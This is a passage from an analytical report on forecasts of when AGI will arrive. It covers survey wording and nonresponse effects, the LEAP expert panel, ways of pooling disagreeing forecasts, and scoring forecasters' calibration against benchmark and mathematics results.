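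Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the dates or of the probabilities. He is moderately confident about merging HLMI with FAOL, but if many people misread the FAOL question as being about adoption, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events. The mean is probably better for readers who want the chance of AGI in the next decade, because it gives weight to the people who think AGI could come soon.

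He is most confident about showing how much the respondents disagree, a change that doesn't affect the dates. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%. The narrow 95% confidence band in the published graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the respondents' own curves would cover nearly the whole graph.

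The respondents don't seem to know how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Whether people keep their opinions

A group's average can stay the same while its members change their minds. The only direct evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 recontacted the 352 people from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers to the same question.

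In 2016, these 49 people put the 50% date for HLMI at 2062, and in 2019 they put it at 2076. Their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, which lowers the hazard from 14% to 11% per decade (calculated here). The change isn't statistically significant in the main tests, so it may be chance. It also depends on the wording, since only those who gave probabilities moved noticeably later (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.86 for those who named years). With so few people, one can conclude at most that three years of progress did not make them expect HLMI sooner.

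Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new people in 2019 and got a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when they averaged it in the same way. The dates are close even though the surveys used different definitions. The new respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. That is much easier to achieve than the 2016 survey's standard of every task, so it should have produced an earlier date. Researchers may have become more pessimistic by just enough to cancel the difference. A simpler explanation is that many people answer a question about human-level AI in general and pay little attention to the exact definition.

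Forecasts for specific tasks also seem to have little connection with forecasts for HLMI. In the 2019 survey, people who expected AI to reach particular milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level AI early. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen years. Compared with respondents in 2016, those in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks but a date fourteen years earlier for HLMI. People who based their HLMI forecasts on forecasts for its parts would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

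### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey did not respond, and their answers could have changed the result a great deal. Suppose respondents gave HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 50%, and the others would have averaged 30%. The average for everyone would be 33%.

The organisers tried to prevent a gap like this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AGI less reason to take part. Payment and repeated reminders brought in people with little interest in the subject. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of only 4%.

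Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Respondents' forecasts for HLMI did not differ significantly by citations or years in the field, although some of the groups compared had fewer than 50 people.

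In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, and similar gaps appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. None of the surveys explains the gap. The 2019 result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors that Zhang and colleagues tested, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that keeps recurring. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a perfectly representative sample would give an earlier date, though by less than a year (calculated here).

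A more serious problem is that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think this is because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. These researchers see the strongest models before release, and METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that such access can change a forecast considerably. But they also have money and reputation invested in fast progress, which may bias their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the whole field may have a similar bias, because surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. A 100% response rate would not fix that, since pessimists may never have entered the field.

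### What the answers are evidence of

The survey is good evidence about what researchers believe. It shows that they have no consensus on whether AGI is near or far, and that anyone who cites "the experts" for either view is choosing among them. It also detects changes well, because a constant fault in the wording should affect each round in about the same way. Researchers did come to expect HLMI much sooner between 2022 and 2023. The shift was highly significant among people who named years (p = 0.0001), and respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as the full sample.

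The evidence about AGI itself is much weaker. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. That works when people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel those that are too late. Surveying more people doesn't remove an error they all share, and the wording effects are shared errors. The same population can't be right about both 17 years and 34, so at least one of the wordings must have pushed the average well away from what the researchers' knowledge supports.

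Grace defends the surveys because every decision about whether to rush or regulate AI already rests on a guess about the future, and she would rather use the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. Both points seem right, and together they suggest treating the survey's forecasts as a wide range. If asking for years instead of probabilities changed the answers by the same proportion in December 2024 as in 2023, the 2024 survey's 18-year wait for HLMI would be about 13 years under one wording and 25 under the other. The hazard would then be between 24% and 42% per decade (calculated here). This range doesn't account for the much later answers about occupations.

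## Comparing and combining forecasts from different groups

In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders and Metaculus users both gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Two to three months later, experts on the LEAP panel gave dates that imply only about a 12% chance by the end of 2033 (calculated here). New evidence from those months can't explain a gap that large. Different definitions may explain some of it, but the forecasts also depend heavily on who makes them.

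### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel monthly for three years. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little systematic work had covered the full range of views among experts and the public. The panel began with 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

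In the April and May 2026 round, superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same answers to the AGI question. The median in both groups was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The groups differed more on a nearer milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

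An expert's profession makes little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared every pair of professions on its questions about AI progress in the first three rounds, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups gave fairly similar answers, but people within each group disagreed widely.

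#### How the panel's views moved

LEAP does not yet show how forecast dates for AGI have changed, because the next two rounds, in May to July 2026, produced no new ones. The closest evidence comes from a question about AI's impact by 2040, which the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Panelists placed AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

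Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. But after the same nine months of news, 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% had lowered it by that much.

In the May and June round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, so a government could delay AGI's arrival by this definition by keeping a finished system off the market. Some panelists may have chosen later AGI dates for that reason.

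### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's best-known result from 2025 is about a rapid-progress scenario in which, by the end of 2030, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the experts were predicting what share of the panel would choose it.

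The share of the panel that someone expects to choose "rapid" matches their own probability of rapid progress only in a special case. If the whole panel always chose the correct scenario, the share would be either 0% or 100%, and someone who thought rapid progress was 23% likely should expect a share of 23% on average. But a realistic panel makes mistakes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a person with the same 23% belief who expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if rapid progress happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should give a probability of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, that the panel chooses "rapid".

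By December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because they can check that forecast against the panel's choices in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepted the need for questions that somebody can score, but pointed out that two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One might expect rapid progress and trust the panel, while the other thinks the panel will choose almost at random. titotal proposed also asking for each expert's own probability.

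Nobody knows which question the experts thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and if most of the panel did the same, 23% may be close to what they believed. The figure is still usable as a rough indication, and titotal doesn't think the error undermines the rest of the report.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, also objected to the slow scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" encourages people to expect more. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists choose the scenario that *best matches* their expectations, so the slow option also covers progress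 slower than it describes. Murphy added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

In later rounds, the institute has instead told panelists to assume a scenario of slow or rapid progress and asked what would follow, as in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Readers can then supply their own probability for each scenario.

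### Other groups and individuals

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | None stated | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Experts in the same tournament | October 2022 | Same | None stated | 3% by 2030, 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | January 2023 | AI passes a very demanding Turing test | None stated | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
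| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | AGI, with no clear definition | None stated | Two to five years away |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | None stated | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people | None stated | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
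| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Same | Same | 50% by 2047 |
| The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | None stated | By 2030, with no probability |

The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months. The 169 participants worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other topic in the tournament. By 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.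 Forecasters chosen for the same skill had gone from being far more sceptical than experts to being slightly less sceptical, though the two panels may contain different people.

The tournament also shows that different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Participants forecast when an AI would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields, programming problems and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus users had a median of 2040 for their own definition of AGI. That definition also requires robotic skills, which the tournament's didn't, although 80,000 Hours treats the two as the same. The superforecasters therefore gave a date 20 years later than Metaculus users did, for what looks like an easier event.

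Even participants in the same tournament gave conflicting answers at different times. During the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20.5% and experts put it at 45.5%. In a survey after it ended, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% by 2070, and experts gave 25%, although both groups were now considering a date 20 years later. The survey used a more demanding definition, under which cheap AI can fully replace human labour or transforms the economy just as deeply. The gap may also reflect who answered, because only about 30 of the 80 superforecasters and 12 to 15 of the 89 experts had answered the tournament's question about Bostrom's statement, and they may have been the ones most interested in AI.

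Metaculus has nearly 2,000 forecasts on its AGI question. A copy of the question page on Longterm Wiki, apparently from mid-March 2026, shows a median of September 2032, slightly earlier than the February median.

Patel expects AIs to match the best humans at AI research before they do so in every field. On 13 November he said that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research were a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away" (quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). Less than a year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had called himself moderately bearish in the short term.

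### Why people join each group

Suppose 10% of well-informed people expect AGI by 2035, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join an organisation that works on AGI. They will then make up about 53% of its members. A survey of the organisation would find that most members expect AGI by 2035, but that result would mostly reflect who joined, even if every member were honest and thoughtful.

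Selection bias affects company leaders more than anyone. People who think AGI is fifty years away rarely found a company to build it, and they would struggle to raise billions of dollars if they did. Leaders also gain from predicting early dates, which attract investors, staff and attention. But they see the next generation of AI before anyone else, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. Todd, who compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months, suggests discounting leaders' forecasts because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

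The AI safety leaders have no product to sell, but selection affects their forecasts too. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Half of them put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and the latest answer was 2045. In a comment on the survey, titotal noted that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to go into AI safety. People who worry about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting.

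Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that community and then polled them. One of the organisers replied that many people probably answered before they read the memos, and that many had thought about the questions in advance. This is a fair defence against the charge that the memos changed the dates people gave, but it doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

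Some attendees thought their definition of AGI pushed their forecasts later because it includes manual jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet in this respect, but LEAP's experts still gave much later dates.

Metaculus users choose their own questions, and those who forecast AGI seem to have an unusual interest in AI. Superforecasters are less likely to have that bias, since they earned the title by forecasting politics and world events. But those forecasts usually covered months or a few years, and people who are good at them may not be good at forecasting an event that has never happened. LEAP is the most varied of these groups because its organisers sought out prominent people from several fields, though its members still have to be willing to answer long surveys about AI every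 month.

Another group with no obvious stake in AGI also gives early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess was 2032, with 90% confidence in AGI by 2040. This is some evidence that people outside AI companies and the AI safety community also expect AGI early, but the respondents may have got their dates from those two groups.

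### Three ways to pool forecasts

A reader who wants one number has to combine forecasts that disagree. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI arriving within the decade at 5%, 20% and 60%.

- The mean is (5 + 20 + 60)/3, or 28%.
- The median is the middle answer, 20%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 21%.

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For *n* forecasts, the pooled probability *P* satisfies

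$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here the three odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197 and its cube root is 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21%.

The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the three groups understands the problem but has no idea which. It is also good for planning, because it gives some weight to a minority who see a serious danger. 80,000 Hours compares the disagreement about AGI to a case where 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't. The median expert would tell you to board, but averaging their views gives a 30% chance of an explosion, so you would stay at the airport.

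The mean has another advantage for AGI dates. The average chance for the 2030s plus the average chance for the 2040s equals the average chance for both decades together. If forecasts are combined with the geometric mean of odds instead, the chances for the separate decades may not sum to the chance for the whole period.

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or based on a misreading, as in a large survey. If a group's median forecast is 20%, raising the highest answer from 60% to 99% doesn't change it. This is a drawback when the person with the most extreme forecast knows something the others don't, as an evaluator who has seen a company's unreleased models might.

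The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of forecasters who have thought hard about whether they mean 5% or 1%. It also gives the same result whether the forecasts are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose all three people see a result that doubles their odds. Their probabilities become 9.5%, 33% and 75%, with a mean of 39%. But averaging their original probabilities gives 28%, and then doubling the odds gives 44%. The geometric mean of odds gives 35% in either order (all figures calculated for this report).

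#### Percentages and "1 in X"

Pooling by odds is risky if people can't express small probabilities well. Bouchard describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, in which the format of the question changed the answers. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

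Either format could mislead. A percentage scale encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and 1% is already a large chance of extinction. The examples in the other version might have drawn people towards odds as low as those of freak accidents. Murphy regards this as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not as a sign that wording affects every forecast so strongly. That seems right for most AGI forecasts, which are well above zero, but wording could still have a large effect on forecasts that give AGI almost no chance in the next few years.

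If the person who said 5% in the example above had answered "1 in 15 million" instead, the mean would fall only from 28% to 27%, and the median would stay at 20%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 21% to 0.3% (calculated here). Anyone who uses the geometric mean should check any tiny probability with the person who gave it, or set a minimum such as 1%.

### Sources that have read one another

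None of these formulas takes into account whether the forecasters share evidence. Suppose two people both start from 4%, the central estimate that Davidson's method gives for a decade, and each sees evidence that multiplies the odds by six, which raises their estimates to 20%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined estimate is still 20%. If their evidence is entirely independent, the odds rise by a factor of 36 and the combined estimate is 60% (calculated here), even though their published forecasts are the same as in the first case.

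Shared errors also limit what a large group can add. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean forecast is about as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people who are equally good. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 safety leaders would count as two people. Even at 0.1 they would count as about nine (both calculated here). The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small in a group whose members read the same essays and work with one another.

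The 2022 tournament shows how forecasts draw on each other. To explain its AGI forecast, one team cited Ajeya Cotra's latest date, the Metaculus forecast, the 2022 survey of AI researchers and Holden Karnofsky's estimate. Karnofsky's summary had drawn on expert surveys, Cotra's model and Davidson's prior, so Cotra's work reached the team by at least two routes. Averaging the tournament forecast with those from Metaculus, Cotra and the researcher survey would count much of the same thinking more than once.

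Some forecasters have also been part of more than one group. Eli Lifland was one of the leaders of Samotsvety before he worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Benjamin Todd wrote the forecast on 80,000 Hours and has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published their new dates five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and Patel published his three days after that. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists METR's report among the materials for its interview with him. The two forecasts are probably based partly on the same evidence, so Patel's adds less support than it would if he had never seen the report.

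A practical remedy is to put sources that share people, readers or evidence into one cluster, pool the forecasts within each cluster, and then pool the clusters' results. The table does this for the three forecasts at the start of this section: 50% from the safety leaders, 50% from Metaculus and 12% from LEAP's experts. It does not adjust for the differences between their definitions, and all its figures were calculated for this report.

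| How to count the forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As three separate sources | 37% | 50% | 34% |
| With the safety leaders and Metaculus as one cluster | 31% | 31% | 27% |

Putting the first two groups together is a judgement, made because both select for interest in AI. Someone could reasonably object that many Metaculus users have no connection to AI safety, and put Metaculus in its own cluster. This decision changes the mean by 6 points and the median by 19, while using the geometric mean of odds instead of the mean changes the result by only 3 or 4.

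## Testing whether the forecasters are calibrated

A record of who has forecast well would help readers decide how much weight to give each group. Scoring forecasts is straightforward, but building a record also requires enough events to score, and AGI can arrive only once.

### How to score a forecast

The most direct test of calibration is to group past forecasts by probability and count how many events in each group happened. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 20% chance to each of fifty unrelated events, about ten should happen. Luck could easily produce anything from five to fifteen (calculated here), so detecting a small bias requires a large group of forecasts.

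Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. Tournaments therefore use scores that also reward people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

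Here *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a version called the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It runs from 0% to 100%, gives 50% to someone who always says 50%, and ranks forecasters in the same order as the original score.

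The log score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both scores.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets twice the log penalty of one who said 10%, but only a slightly worse Brier score. The log score therefore makes it easier to spot people who were nearly certain and wrong. Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 30%, someone who says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while someone who says 10% can expect a worse score of 0.25.

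### How many events a test needs

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in each decade and another gives it 10%. If a decade passes without AGI, the second gets the better score, but both thought that outcome was likely, the first at 70% and the second at 90%. The decade is therefore evidence for the second forecaster by odds of only 9 to 7, and it would take twelve such decades to reach 20 to 1 (calculated here).

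Now suppose there were many independent events comparable to AGI, and that each really had a 30% chance. Every event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 3, and every one that doesn't multiplies them by 7/9. The average gain per event, in logarithms, is

$$0.3\ln 3 + 0.7\ln\tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.154$$

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the test needs about 20 events. If six of the 20 happen, as expected, the odds are 22 to 1. If only four happen, the odds are about 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. With 20 events, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is only 58% (all calculated here).

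Forecasters of human extinction have the same problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The usual substitute is to score people on smaller questions about AI that have already been answered.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results on AI.

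| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But better language models probably raised all four. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts (all calculated here). The table is good evidence that both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but the four forecasts may reflect little more than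 a single repeated mistake.

The experts did better on AI, but this may not mean they understood it better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

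Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

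Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that progress on tests such as MATH landed in the far upper tail of those forecasts. By the second year, AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself made the best calibrated forecasts.

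By 2025, at least some forecasters had caught up with the pace of AI progress. The AI Digest, a website that tracks that progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best AI benchmark scores at the end of that year. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, describes most respondents as fairly junior.

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
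|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that suggested their models could carry out cyberattacks.

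LEAP's panel was more varied but still underestimated progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented that the jump was smaller than it looks, because 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved 3 of the 15. Even so, the score came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

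In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, as it did before 2024. At the four-month pace since then, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year (both calculated here). Many panelists may have been using an out-of-date trend.

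### Forecasts of AI's effects

People who forecast benchmark scores well can still be wrong about AI's effects in the world. The AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

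They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. These forecasters expected AI to change the world soon, yet they underestimated its sales and overestimated public concern about it, so their mistakes don't point to a simple correction, such as moving every forecast earlier.

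### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

Short-run forecasting scores would be most useful if the most accurate forecasters also shared a view about AGI, but so far they don't seem to. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

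Forecasters can agree about what scores AI systems will get on benchmarks but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Their disagreement is largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts from both men would do little to show which is right.

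The 2022 tournament is the only one of these studies designed to look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. Its organisers compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the long-run beliefs concerned risk rather than the date of AGI. A link between accuracy on AI questions and beliefs about when AGI will arrive could therefore still exist, though nobody has found one.

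### Mathematics as a test of forecasting a breakthrough

Benchmark scores usually rise in steps that a forecaster can extrapolate. The Millennium Prize problems are a harder test for forecasters because each is either solved or unsolved, with no intermediate score to extrapolate. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture.

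Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but experts differed widely. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

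In October 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2050. In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 Metaculus users was December 2035 for a stricter event, which requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve… a Millennium Prize Problem* (2024)).

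AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months of the LEAP survey. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in a joint statement (reprinted in full in IT之家, *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？*, 2026).

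Assuming a constant hazard, LEAP's 10% by the end of 2027 implies about a 5% chance by September 2026, and the 2023 survey's date implies about 7% (both calculated here). Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this result alone can't show that the experts were badly calibrated. It also attracts attention because it was surprising, so a fair test would include all of LEAP's questions. Even so, it favours, by odds of 5 to 1, an expert who said 50% by 2030 over one who said 10%, a large ratio for one event.

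#### Why the forecasts were low

The experts' written reasons are more informative than the score. Many who gave low probabilities argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That is 4% a year, which gives a 19% chance of another solution, by people or AI, by the end of 2030 (calculated here). The median expert's 20% for AI was therefore about the same as an estimate based only on the prize's history.

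Others argued that current language models couldn't do this kind of mathematics, and that it would take "entirely new architectures". Their claim that a breakthrough is missing now looks wrong for these problems. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude, a language model, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

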